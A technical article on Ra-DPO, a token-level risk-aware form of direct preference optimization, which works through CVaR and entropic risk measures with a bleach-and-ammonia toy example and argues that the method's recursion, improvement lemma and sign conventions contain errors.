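# Token-level nested risk measures in direct preference optimization

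## Background: preference training, token-by-token generation and risk measures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Unlike the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), DPO needs no separate model to score responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and many variants have followed.

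Some variants of direct preference optimization (DPO) borrow from the mathematics of financial risk. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and these variants treat each token as a decision. Ordinary methods value a decision by the average of its possible outcomes. These variants instead use a risk measure, which reduces the possible outcomes to one number and gives bad ones extra weight. One example is Ra-DPO, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. It builds on TDPO, a token-level form of DPO that Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*.

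### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the response is. Nobody observes this number. Annotators only reveal which of two responses they prefer, and the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two things. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the dispreferred one. Then

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp r(x, y_w) / (exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

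where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A lead of 1 in reward gives the better response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts. As Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out, preference data therefore fix the reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt: add 5 to the reward of every answer to one question and no predicted preference changes.

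Chasing reward alone could pull a model a long way from sensible text, so RLHF adds a penalty for distance from a reference model, π_ref. This is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and it stays fixed while the trained model, π_θ, moves away from it. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same options z,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z) / q(z)),

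which is the average of the log-ratio when the options turn up with the probabilities in p. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Suppose the reference model gives two candidate tokens the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the trained model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) is 0.144 and KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is 0.071. They differ because the second token's probability has fallen tenfold, and KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) weights that fall by 0.1, while KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) weights it by 0.01. RLHF and DPO use KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) on whole responses. Zeng and colleagues define a sequential KL divergence, which adds up the next-token KL divergences at each position of a response, and their method uses it with the order KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

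With this in hand, the training objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses from π_θ and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. DPO rests on the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Inside the average stands r − β log(π_θ/π_ref), which is the same as −β log(π_θ / (π_ref exp(r/β))). Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) turns π_ref exp(r/β) into a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π_θ to that distribution. The first term does not depend on π_θ and the second can at best be zero. So the best model is

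π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In this formula, a smaller β makes the same difference in reward change the odds more. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every text the model could write. But one can solve the formula for the reward:

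r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The second term depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry model, which only uses differences. Putting the trained model in the place of π_best gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(u), with u = β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

Training minimises the average of this loss over the pairs in the data. DPO's implicit reward is β times the log-probability ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The loss has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

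Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −35. After some training, the model being trained gives both −38. The log-probability ratios are then +2 and −3, so u = 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The implied probability of the recorded preference is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.474, down from log 2, or 0.693, at the start of training, when both ratios were zero. The gradient pushes u upwards with a weight of σ(−u), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, so DPO gives less weight to pairs it already ranks well.

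In this example, the trained model is exactly as likely to write the bad response as the good one, yet DPO counts the pair as more right than wrong because the reference model favoured the bad response by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 would have given the same loss, although the trained model would then write the *preferred* response about 55 times less often than the reference model did. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, list this as a known problem: DPO can lower the reward of preferred responses as long as the gap to the dispreferred ones grows. The trained model can therefore have a low DPO loss despite considerable model drift, meaning movement of its token probabilities away from those of the reference model.

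### Text as a sequence of decisions

The derivation above treats a whole response as one action with one reward, but language models generate text one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) recasts DPO to fit this process by describing generation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. The state s_t is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a_t is the next token, from a fixed vocabulary. The next state is s_t with a_t added at the end, and the episode stops at an end-of-text token.

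Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is certain. If it chooses the word "water", it gets exactly that word, whereas a robot that decides to step forward may still slip. All the randomness in the process comes from the model's sampling of this token and later ones.

Reward is the awkward part. Annotators judge complete responses, and in classical RLHF the learned reward accordingly arrives only at the last token. The usual way round this is to assume that the reward of the response is a sum of token rewards which nobody sees. The log-probability ratio splits up in the same manner without any assumption, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

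log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σ log(π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)).

The +2 for the preferred response above could be the sum of 0.1, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.1 over four tokens, with most of the change coming from the second.

Zeng and colleagues apply three quantities from reinforcement learning to text. The *state value* V(s) is the average future reward if the model continues from the text so far, s. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same average if the next token is a. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much higher the average reward is with that token than with the model's usual continuation.

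Suppose someone asks how to whiten bathroom grout, and the model has written "mix the bleach with". Its next token is "water" with probability 0.98 and "ammonia" with probability 0.02. Suppose also that every response that continues with "water" earns a reward of 1, and every response that continues with "ammonia" earns −20, because bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas. The action values are then 1 and −20, and the state value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = 0.58. The advantages are 0.42 and −20.58. Weighted by the model's own probabilities, advantages always sum to zero, as these do.

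Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward is consistent with this token-level view. At the optimum, β times the log-probability ratio of a single token equals the token's reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. This is an advantage, where value includes a penalty for distance from the reference model. Although DPO was derived for whole responses, a model trained with it also provides a score for each token.

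Values of this kind can be estimated for real text. Xiao and colleagues define the quality of a prefix as the expected quality of the complete responses that follow from it, which is a state value. They took 1,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, cut the responses off at various lengths, had two language models write several completions for each prefix, and scored the results with a reward model. The gap between preferred and dispreferred prefixes appeared very early, grew with length and then levelled off. This is decent evidence that early tokens carry much of the difference in quality, at least as measured by one reward model. But the scores are averages, so a prefix that leads to a terrible response once in fifty completions could still score well.

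### Two risk measures on one distribution

In the grout example, the model's reward is 1 in 98% of cases and −20 in the remaining 2%, so its mean reward is 0.58. A second model that always tells the user to ask at a hardware shop gets a reward of 0.5 every time. Anyone who compares the models by mean reward picks the first.

A risk measure, written Φ, can reverse that. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share q of outcomes. With q = 0.05, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% at −20 and another 3% at 1, so

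CVaR = (0.02 × (−20) + 0.03 × 1) / 0.05 = −7.4.

With q = 1 the worst share includes every outcome, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. CVaR can equivalently be defined as the maximum over all numbers η of η − (1/q) × (average shortfall of the reward below η), which is more convenient in proofs. In the example the maximum is at η = 1, where the average shortfall is 0.02 × 21 = 0.42, and 1 − 0.42/0.05 gives −7.4 again.

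The entropic risk measure takes another route to the same end. For a random reward X and a parameter μ > 0 it is

Φ(X) = −(1/μ) log(average of exp(−μX)).

The exponential magnifies bad outcomes before averaging, and the logarithm brings the result back to the scale of rewards. With μ = 0.1, the average is 0.98 × 0.905 + 0.02 × 7.389 = 1.0345, its logarithm is 0.0339 and the measure is −0.34. The measure approaches the mean as μ shrinks to zero and the worst outcome as μ grows.

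| Rule | Setting | Value of the risky model | Value of the dull model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (none) | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| CVaR | q = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| CVaR | q = 0.05 | −7.4 | 0.5 |
| CVaR | q = 0.02 | −20 | 0.5 |
| Entropic | μ = 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Entropic | μ = 0.1 | −0.34 | 0.5 |
| Entropic | μ = 0.5 | −12.18 | 0.5 |

The risky model still scores higher under very mild risk aversion (μ = 0.01), but the dull one scores higher under every other risk-averse setting in the table. CVaR at q = 0.02 depends only on the disasters, so it stays at −20 even if the reward of all the good answers rises from 1 to 100. The entropic measure uses every outcome, with weights that rise exponentially as the outcomes get worse.

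Here CVaR means the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes, so a small q means strong risk aversion. Many papers instead use the level 1 − q, under which 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. The appendix of Zhang and colleagues follows this convention, with a factor 1/(1 − α), and defines CVaR for costs, where large numbers are bad. If 0.95 were read as q, it would mean the average over all but the best 5%, which is close to no risk aversion.

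Differing sign conventions also cause confusion. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) writes the entropic measure with a minus sign in front, as above, so higher values are better. Zhang and colleagues omit the minus sign in their appendix, which would turn −0.34 into +0.34 and make higher values worse.

Four properties of risk measures come up again in later sections, stated here for rewards.

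- *Translation invariance*: Φ(X + c) = Φ(X) + c for any fixed number c. A certain bonus of 3 raises the value by 3, so a reward already earned can move outside Φ.
- *Monotonicity*: if X is at least as good as Y in every case, then Φ(X) is at least Φ(Y).
- *Concavity*: for a share λ between 0 and 1, Φ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) is at least λΦ(X) + (1 − λ)Φ(Y). Spreading a stake over two gambles never looks worse than the average of the two taken singly. If X and Y each pay −20 in a different 2% of cases and 1 otherwise, half of each pays −9.5 in 4% of cases. CVaR at q = 0.02 is then −9.5, against −20 for either alone.
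- *Positive homogeneity*: Φ(λX) = λΦ(X) for every λ > 0. Doubling all the stakes doubles the value.

CVaR has all four properties, which makes it a "coherent" risk measure. The entropic measure has the first three but lacks the last, positive homogeneity. Doubling the rewards in the example, to 2 and −40, doubles CVaR at q = 0.05 from −7.4 to −14.8. The entropic measure at μ = 0.1 goes from −0.34 to −6.39, nearly nineteen times as far below zero. This matters for DPO because β scales the log-probability ratio, and only positive homogeneity guarantees that β can be moved from inside Φ to outside it.

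Zhang and colleagues require only that a risk measure be concave and translation invariant. The formulas in their appendix do not meet these conditions as written. A minus sign is missing, so a bonus of 3 lowers the entropic measure by 3. Also, measures for costs are convex, whereas those for rewards are concave. Flipping the signs fixes this, so the error is minor, but the appendix formulas cannot be used in the main text without that change.

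### Once, or at every step

A model generates a response token by token, so Φ can be applied at different points. A *static* risk measure applies it once, to the distribution of total reward over whole responses. For example, the CVaR at q = 0.05 of a model's responses to a prompt is the average reward of the worst 5%.

A *nested* (or iterated) risk measure applies Φ at every step to the value of the possible continuations, working back from the end of the response to the prompt. With step rewards G₀ to G_T, it has the form Φ(G₀ + Φ(G₁ + … + Φ(G_T))), so each value passed back already gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

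The nested form is attractive in theory because of time consistency, which means, roughly, that if one plan is sure to look better than another at the next step, it already looks better now. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. In text generation, the reward comes once, for the whole response. *RA-PbRL* (2024), a theoretical study of risk-aware learning from preferences, proves that with such rewards, measures based on a tail share of outcomes, such as CVaR, have unique and computable values in both their static and nested versions. Its guarantees concern an algorithm built for the purpose and do not automatically carry over to DPO.

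The motive for using risk measures is that maximising expected utility, the prevailing practice, frequently hides improbable but grave risks, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). In the grout example, the model with the better average recommends a poisonous mixture once in fifty answers, so 20,000 of every million answers would be dangerous. The mixture depends on a single token, so aversion to risk at each token might reduce that number. Whether it does depends on which uncertain quantity goes into Φ. In the example, that quantity was a reward that falls steeply when a user could get hurt. Zhang and colleagues address the risk of drift from the reference model, but a model can drift far without harming anybody, or stay close to a reference model that was harmful from the start.

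## Where the risk measure sits in the token-by-token value recursion

A nested risk measure applies Φ at every step. But each step of text generation has two parts: the model picks a token, and the text moves to its next state. Φ can attach to either part, and the choice decides whether it has any effect. Zhang and colleagues attach it to the next state. Their recursion for Ra-DPO is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(V(s′)),

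V(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the tokens a that the model might pick at s,

where s is the text so far, R(s, a) is the unobserved reward of token a, and s′ is the text with a added. At the end of the response V is the final reward, and one works backwards from there to the prompt. If Φ is the ordinary mean, Q and V are the usual action value and state value. Some of their formulas also contain a discount factor for later tokens, but they set it to 1 before they write down the loss, so one can ignore it.

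### How the state carries past rewards

Nobody can compute this recursion directly, because nobody knows R(s, a): a total reward of 1 over two tokens could be 0.4 + 0.6 or equally well 3 − 2. The way round this comes from *RA-PbRL*, which drops the step rewards and lets the whole reward arrive at the end:

Q̃(s, a) = Φ(Ṽ(s′)),

Ṽ(s) = average of Q̃(s, a) over tokens,

Ṽ(complete response) = r(x, y).

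The second line is Zhang and colleagues' version; *RA-PbRL* has no average there, which will matter shortly.

For this to work, the state must contain everything that affects the final reward. This is a restriction in robotics, where a robot can reach the same position with or without hitting a wall. *RA-PbRL* therefore adds the history to the state, which is called state augmentation. This is unnecessary in text generation because the state is already the full text, and each text has only one possible predecessor, the same text without its last token.

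The two recursions agree in the following sense: Ṽ(s) equals V(s) plus the reward earned before s. The proof runs backwards from the end of the response, where the claim is true by definition. Suppose that it holds for the next state s′, and let C be the reward earned before s. Then Ṽ(s′) = V(s′) + R(s, a) + C. The text so far fixes C, and the text with a added fixes R(s, a), so both are plain numbers. Translation invariance moves them out of Φ:

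Q̃(s, a) = Φ(V(s′) + R(s, a) + C) = Φ(V(s′)) + R(s, a) + C = Q(s, a) + C.

Averaging over tokens gives Ṽ(s) = V(s) + C. C is zero at the prompt, so both recursions give the prompt the same value no matter how one splits the reward among the tokens.

The two recursions would disagree under a rule without translation invariance, because the value of what may follow would depend on what had gone before. Suppose a rule averages the square roots of a gamble's payoffs and squares the result. It values an even chance of 0 or 4 at 1. For someone who has already earned 5, the same gamble leads to a total of 5 or 9, which the rule values at 6.85 rather than 6. *RA-PbRL* proves its version of the result for measures that put weights on the quantiles of the outcome, such as CVaR. The entropic measure is not one of these, but the argument also covers it because it uses only translation invariance.

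### A certain next state leaves Φ nothing to do

Since the choice of token fixes the next state, V(s′) is a single number, and Φ has no spread of outcomes to work on. For any number c, translation invariance gives Φ(c) = c + Φ(0), and Φ(0) is 0 for both CVaR and the entropic measure. If every outcome is 0.58, the average of the worst 5% is also 0.58. So

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′).

This is the ordinary, risk-neutral recursion. The same argument applies at every token back to the prompt, so Φ drops out throughout and every value is the same whether q is 0.5 or 0.001.

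In the grout example, where "water" or "ammonia" follows "mix the bleach with", the recursion gives Q = Φ(1) = 1 for "water" and Q = Φ(−20) = −20 for "ammonia". It then takes the ordinary probability-weighted average of the two, 0.58. The 2% chance of recommending the poisonous mixture affects the result only through that average, as it would without a risk measure.

*RA-PbRL* has Φ in the same position, where it can account for risk because the policies are deterministic and the environment is random. The agent always takes the same action given the same state and history, so all the randomness is in the next state, inside Φ. With a language model, the randomness is in the choice of token. Zhang and colleagues kept the position of Φ but replaced the deterministic choice of action with an average over tokens, so all the randomness now falls under the average rather than inside Φ.

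The formula would have some effect if part of the text came from outside the model, such as a user's reply or a search tool's output. Φ would then make the values risk-averse about what the user or tool might return, but risk-neutral about the model's own sampling. Ra-DPO trains on single responses, which contain no such outside text.

In the version with the whole reward at the end, Zhang and colleagues attach one further, random token to the state inside Φ. Read literally, this would apply Φ to every second token and the average to the ones in between. This detail does not seem to fix the formula, because it seems very unlikely that anybody intended that reading, and their proofs do not use it.

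### The placement that the proofs use

The proofs do something else. Zhang and colleagues define a risk-aware advantage,

Ã(s, z) = Q̃(s, z) − Φ(Ṽ(s)),

for a candidate next token z. If Ṽ(s) is the average in their recursion, it is a single number, and this is just the ordinary advantage. In the proof of the theorem that leads to the loss (their Theorem 3.6), however, Φ(Ṽ(s)) turns into Φ(Q̃(s, z)), with z drawn at random from the reference model. That step deletes the average over tokens and puts Φ in its place. The two expressions are equal when Φ is the mean, but otherwise they can be far apart. In the grout example with CVaR at q = 0.05, Φ of the average is 0.58, whereas Φ over the draw of the next token is −7.4.

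Their proof that the two recursions agree makes the same substitution. It sets Ṽ(s) equal to Φ of what follows, without averaging over tokens. The corresponding proof in *RA-PbRL* also omits the average, but correctly, because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state.

So the recursion that the derivation of Ra-DPO needs is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ over z drawn from π_ref(· | s′) of Q(s′, z),

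with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) at the last token. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = Φ over z drawn from π_ref(· | s) of Q(s, z),

and the advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The argument about past rewards survives the move: the reward earned before s is still a fixed number when the model draws z, so translation invariance still takes it out of Φ.

An example with two decisions shows the difference. Suppose the reference model opens its answer with "Mix" 90% of the time. It then always continues to "mix the bleach with" and chooses between "water" and "ammonia". The other 10% of the time, it opens with "Ask" and sends the user to a hardware shop, for a reward of 0.5.

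| Quantity | Φ on the next state (same as the mean) | Φ on the reference model's draw (CVaR, q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prompt | 0.572 | −7.4 |
| Q of "Mix" | 0.58 | −7.4 |
| Q of "Ask" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of "Mix" | 0.008 | 0 |
| Advantage of "Ask" | −0.072 | 7.9 |
| Advantage of "water" | 0.42 | 8.4 |
| Advantage of "ammonia" | −20.58 | −12.6 |

Φ lowers the value of the prefix "mix the bleach with", which raises the advantages of both continuations by the same amount, so "water" beats "ammonia" by 21 in both columns. Φ changes the ranking one decision earlier, where "Mix" falls from slightly better than "Ask" to much worse.

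The training objective turns these values into probabilities. At each state, Zhang and colleagues maximise the average advantage under π_θ minus β times KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). This has the same form as the objective for whole responses, and so has its solution:

π_best(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(Q(s, z)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. V(s) has disappeared because it is the same for every token. (For the same reason no harm comes from their proof of this formula, which subtracts plain Ṽ(s) without Φ.) The reference model's odds of "Mix" against "Ask" are 9 to 1. At β = 1 the risk-neutral values raise them to about 9.7 to 1. With CVaR over the draw of the next token they become about 1 to 300.

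### Whose unlucky tokens

The values in this recursion assume that the *reference model* writes the rest of the response. Φ measures how bad an unfavorable next token from the reference model could be, and the model in training does not affect it.

In the example at β = 1, the solution that makes "Mix" rare also changes what happens after "mix the bleach with". The odds of "ammonia" against "water" fall from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 65 billion. A trained model with those odds could safely open with "Mix" and would earn a reward of practically 1, twice as much as with "Ask". It still opens with "Ask" because training computes the value of "Mix" from the reference model's chance of going on to "ammonia".

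A risk-neutral method that takes its values from the reference model makes the same mistake to a lesser degree, valuing "Mix" at 0.58 instead of nearly 1. Risk aversion enlarges the error because it gives most weight to the reference model's worst draws, which training suppresses most strongly. But training starts from the reference model and never reaches the exact solution, so some caution about the reference model's bad continuations seems sensible. How much caution is right depends on how completely training removes them, which the recursion does not measure.

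Φ also depends on what the annotators noticed. If they had not recognised the mixture as poisonous, "ammonia" would not have a reward of −20, and applying a risk measure to the token draw would not correct the omission.

### What the advantage does and does not establish

Zhang and colleagues support their definition of the advantage with the identity that a response's reward equals the value of the prompt plus the advantages of all the response's tokens. For the answer that opens with "Mix" and continues with "water", the right-hand column of the table gives −7.4 + 0 + 8.4 = 1, and the other column gives 0.572 + 0.008 + 0.42 = 1. They use the identity to rewrite the Bradley-Terry model as a comparison of summed advantages, and derive the loss from that comparison.

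The identity is a weak reason for putting Φ into the definition, though. The advantage of a token is R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). When the advantages are summed along a response, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The identity therefore holds for any V that is 0 for the finished response, whether V is risk-averse, risk-neutral or unrelated to reward.

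A lemma on policy improvement (Lemma 3.3) is supposed to show why the definition matters. It compares an old policy π with a new policy π′, where a policy is a rule for choosing tokens. According to the lemma, if the new policy's tokens have an average advantage of at least zero at every state, measured with the old policy's values, then the value of the prompt is at least as high under the new policy as under the old one. Zhang and colleagues cite this as their reason for thinking that training on the objective improves the model.

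This is a standard result in ordinary reinforcement learning. The sum of the advantages is the reward minus the old value of the prompt, so its average under the new policy is the new policy's expected reward minus that old value. In that setting "value" means expected reward, which completes the proof. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument, but with values that contain Φ. Their proof replaces the new policy's nested value with an average over responses sampled from the new policy. If Φ acts on the draw of tokens, these two quantities differ, and the argument supports only a weaker statement, that the new policy's *average* reward is at least the old policy's *risk-averse* value.

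A one-step example shows the gap. Suppose the old policy yields 0 for certain, and the new one yields +3 or −2 with equal chance. The old value is 0, so the advantages of the two new outcomes are 3 and −2. Their average is 0.5, so the lemma's condition holds. But with CVaR at q = 0.5, the new policy's value is the average of its worse half, which is −2, below the lemma's lower bound of 0. The lemma fails in this example for every q below 5/6, and for the entropic measure with any μ above about 0.164.

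The lemma fails even when the old policy's outcome is not perfectly certain. This case is more realistic, because a language model gives every token some probability. Suppose the old policy yields 0 in 98% of cases, +3 in 1% and −2 in 1%. Its value at q = 0.5 is then −0.04, and the new policy still meets the condition and has a value of −2.

The condition can be very lax. A policy's own advantages average to zero under the mean, but when Φ is applied over the draw of tokens, they average to the mean minus Φ, which is never negative for CVaR and the entropic measure. After "mix the bleach with", that average is 0.58 − (−7.4) = 7.98. A new policy can therefore be worse and still meet the condition. If it writes "ammonia" with probability p, its average advantage is 8.4 − 21p, which stays at or above zero until p reaches 0.4. So a model that recommends the poisonous mixture in 40% of its answers,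 up from 2%, would count as an improvement under the lemma, even though its average reward falls from 0.58 to −7.4 and its CVaR at q = 0.05 falls from −7.4 to −20.

The lemma is true when Φ is applied to the next state, as in the written recursion. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. If the new policy's values are at least as high as the old one's at all later states, then by monotonicity Φ of those values is at least as high too, and so is every Q(s, a). The condition on the average advantage then implies that V(s) is also at least as high under the new policy, and the same step repeats back to the prompt. This holds even when the next state is random. Zhang and colleagues do not include monotonicity in their definition of a risk measure, but they list it among their assumptions when they discuss limitations. For text, Φ has no effect in this position, so the lemma reduces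 to the familiar risk-neutral one.

When Φ is applied to the draw of tokens, the lemma requires Φ of the advantage under the new policy, rather than its average, to be at least zero at every state. The same backward argument proves the lemma under this stricter condition. The gamble on +3 or −2 fails the condition because Φ of its advantages is −2. The model that recommends ammonia in 40% of its answers also fails it.

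Ra-DPO's objective uses the average advantage, but its exact solution is never a bad policy of this sort. The solution multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(Q(s, z)/β)/Z(s), which rises with Q. This moves probability only from worse tokens to better ones, which can never lower CVaR or the entropic measure. The solution therefore meets the stricter condition at every state, and its nested value is at least that of the reference model. In the example with "Mix" and "Ask" at β = 1, the nested value of the prompt at q = 0.05 rises from −7.4 to 0.5.

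The improvement claim thus holds for the exact solution, though for a different reason from the one in the paper. It may not hold for a model that training leaves short of that solution, as any finite run on a finite set of preference pairs will. Such a model may satisfy the lemma's condition and still be riskier than the model it started from. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper does not fix this. Its proof of the lemma is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' May 2025 version, except that the sum stops at the last token of the response instead of running to infinity.

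## Deriving the preference loss and its sequential risk ratio

The best policy at each prefix s depends on Q(s, z), the unobservable value of each candidate next token z. Ra-DPO avoids needing these values by applying DPO's substitution token by token. This leaves one extra term, and the risk measure enters the loss only through it.

### From the token objective to the loss

The starting point is the objective from the previous section, the average advantage minus β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) at each prefix, with its solution π_ref(z | s) exp(Q(s, z)/β) / Z(s). The prefixes come from the responses in the preference data. Solving for Q gives

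Q(s, z) = β log(π_best(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)) + β log Z(s).

In DPO, the corresponding term β log Z(x) cancels because it depends only on the prompt. Here Z depends on the prefix, and two responses have different prefixes once they differ by a token. Zeng and colleagues point out that the terms therefore no longer cancel.

The advantage provides another one. When Φ acts on the reference model's draw of the next token, which is the placement that the proofs use,

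A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(Q(s, z)), with z drawn from π_ref(· | s).

Both values of Q contain the same number β log Z(s). Translation invariance takes it out of Φ, and the subtraction removes it. Write ρ(s, z) for the log-probability ratio of one token, log(π_θ(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)), with the trained model in the place of π_best. Then

A(s, a) = βρ(s, a) − Φ(βρ(s, z)).

Zhang and colleagues justify this step by noting that the average of β log Z(s) is β log Z(s). That argument only covers the case where Φ is the mean, but the translation invariance they have already assumed covers the other cases.

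The last step uses the telescoping sum from the previous section: a response's reward is the value of the prompt plus the advantages of its tokens. Two responses to one prompt share the value of the prompt, so

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(sum of A over y_w − sum of A over y_l).

Zhang et al. and Zeng et al. present this as an equivalence between the Bradley-Terry model and the "regret preference model", in which people compare responses by the advantages of their individual steps.

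Now put in the formula for A. The terms βρ(s, a) add up to β times the log-probability ratio of the whole response. For the other terms, define the risk ratio at a prefix as

RR(s) = −(1/β) Φ(βρ(s, z)), with z drawn from π_ref(· | s),

and let SeqRR(x, y), the sequential risk ratio, be the sum of RR over the prefixes of y. The result is

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(u − δ),

where u is β times the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, exactly as in DPO, and

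δ = β SeqRR(x, y_l) − β SeqRR(x, y_w).

The Ra-DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(u − δ), which is the DPO loss with δ subtracted from u. Here δ is β times the difference between the two sequential risk ratios.

In the numerical example for DPO, β was 0.1 and the log-probability ratios were +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the dispreferred one, which gave u = 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. If the sequential risk ratios are 3 and 8, then δ = 0.5, u − δ = 0, and the loss is 0.693, as it was before training. If a more risk-averse Φ raises the ratios to 10 and 30, then δ = 2 and the loss is 1.70. The two responses have the same probabilities in all three cases, but the loss differs because u depends only on the tokens in the responses, while the sequential risk ratio depends on every token that could have appeared in their place.

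### TDPO as the case of the mean

If Φ is the mean, the risk ratio at a prefix is minus the average of ρ under the reference model. This equals the average of log(π_ref/π_θ), which is KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). The sequential risk ratio is then the sequential KL divergence, and the loss is the one Zeng and colleagues derived for TDPO. Ra-DPO follows their derivation almost line by line, replacing their KL term and keeping DPO's log-probability ratio unchanged.

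The objective penalises KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), but the loss contains the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), because the value of a prefix is an average over the reference model's next tokens. Zeng and colleagues welcomed the reverse divergence as a way to control drift. When they trained a model with DPO on film reviews, its sequential KL divergence grew much faster on dispreferred responses than on preferred ones.

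They also proposed a modified loss, TDPO₂, and called the original TDPO₁. TDPO₂ replaces u − δ with u − αδ₂, where α sets the weight of the correction. δ₂ equals δ, but the training step treats the preferred response's KL term as a constant (a "stop-gradient"), because the original loss tends to increase drift on preferred responses. Zeng and colleagues tried values of α up to 5, found that high ones made the reward hard to optimise, and used 0.5 for their remaining experiments. Zhang and colleagues copy both changes in Ra-DPO₂, with α between 0.3 and 0.9, and call the loss derived above Ra-DPO₁. Neither change follows from the derivation, although α has a natural meaning, given below.

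### A minus sign and a factor of β

The derivation gives a risk ratio of −(1/β) Φ(β log(π_θ/π_ref)) at each prefix. Zhang and colleagues instead write Φ(log(π_ref/π_θ)), which they get by factoring β out of Φ and moving the minus sign inside, which inverts the fraction. Neither step changes the value when Φ is the mean.

Moving the minus sign inside CVaR switches the tail, because reversing the sign of every outcome makes the lowest ones the highest. Minus the lower-tail average of log(π_θ/π_ref) is therefore the *upper*-tail average of log(π_ref/π_θ), so the consistent risk ratio averages over the tokens whose probability has fallen most. Keeping the lower tail after the sign change would instead average over the tokens whose probability has risen most.

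In the two-token example from the background section, the reference model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Here Φ acts directly on the log-probability ratios.

| Φ | Risk ratio with the minus sign outside Φ | Risk ratio with the same Φ after the sign change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| CVaR, q = 0.05 | 2.303 | −0.095 |
| Entropic, μ = 5 | 1.842 | −0.074 |

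The right-hand column is a valid loss for a risk-seeking objective instead of a risk-averse one. Applying a lower-tail average to the reversed ratio is the same as deriving the loss with an upper-tail average, so it values each prefix by the reference model's highest-value tokens. In the grout example with q = 0.05 and β = 1, the prefix "mix the bleach with" is worth 1 instead of −7.4, and the best policy's odds of choosing "Mix" over "Ask" are about 15 to 1 instead of 1 to 300.

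Zhang and colleagues most likely intended the upper tail. Their definition requires Φ to be concave, but when they discuss the loss they describe CVaR as convex, which fits an upper-tail average. The CVaR formula in their appendix, which is for costs, gives the consistent ratio when inserted directly into their final formula. The entropic formula in the same appendix gives an inconsistent ratio because it puts the most weight on tokens whose probability has risen. In the two-token example, it yields 0.074 instead of 1.842. An implementer therefore has to check the sign separately for each risk measure. From here on, "sequential risk ratio" means the consistent version.

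Pulling β out of Φ is correct for CVaR but not for the entropic measure, which lacks positive homogeneity. Writing Φ_μ for the entropic measure with parameter μ,

Φ_μ(βX) = β Φ_βμ(X),

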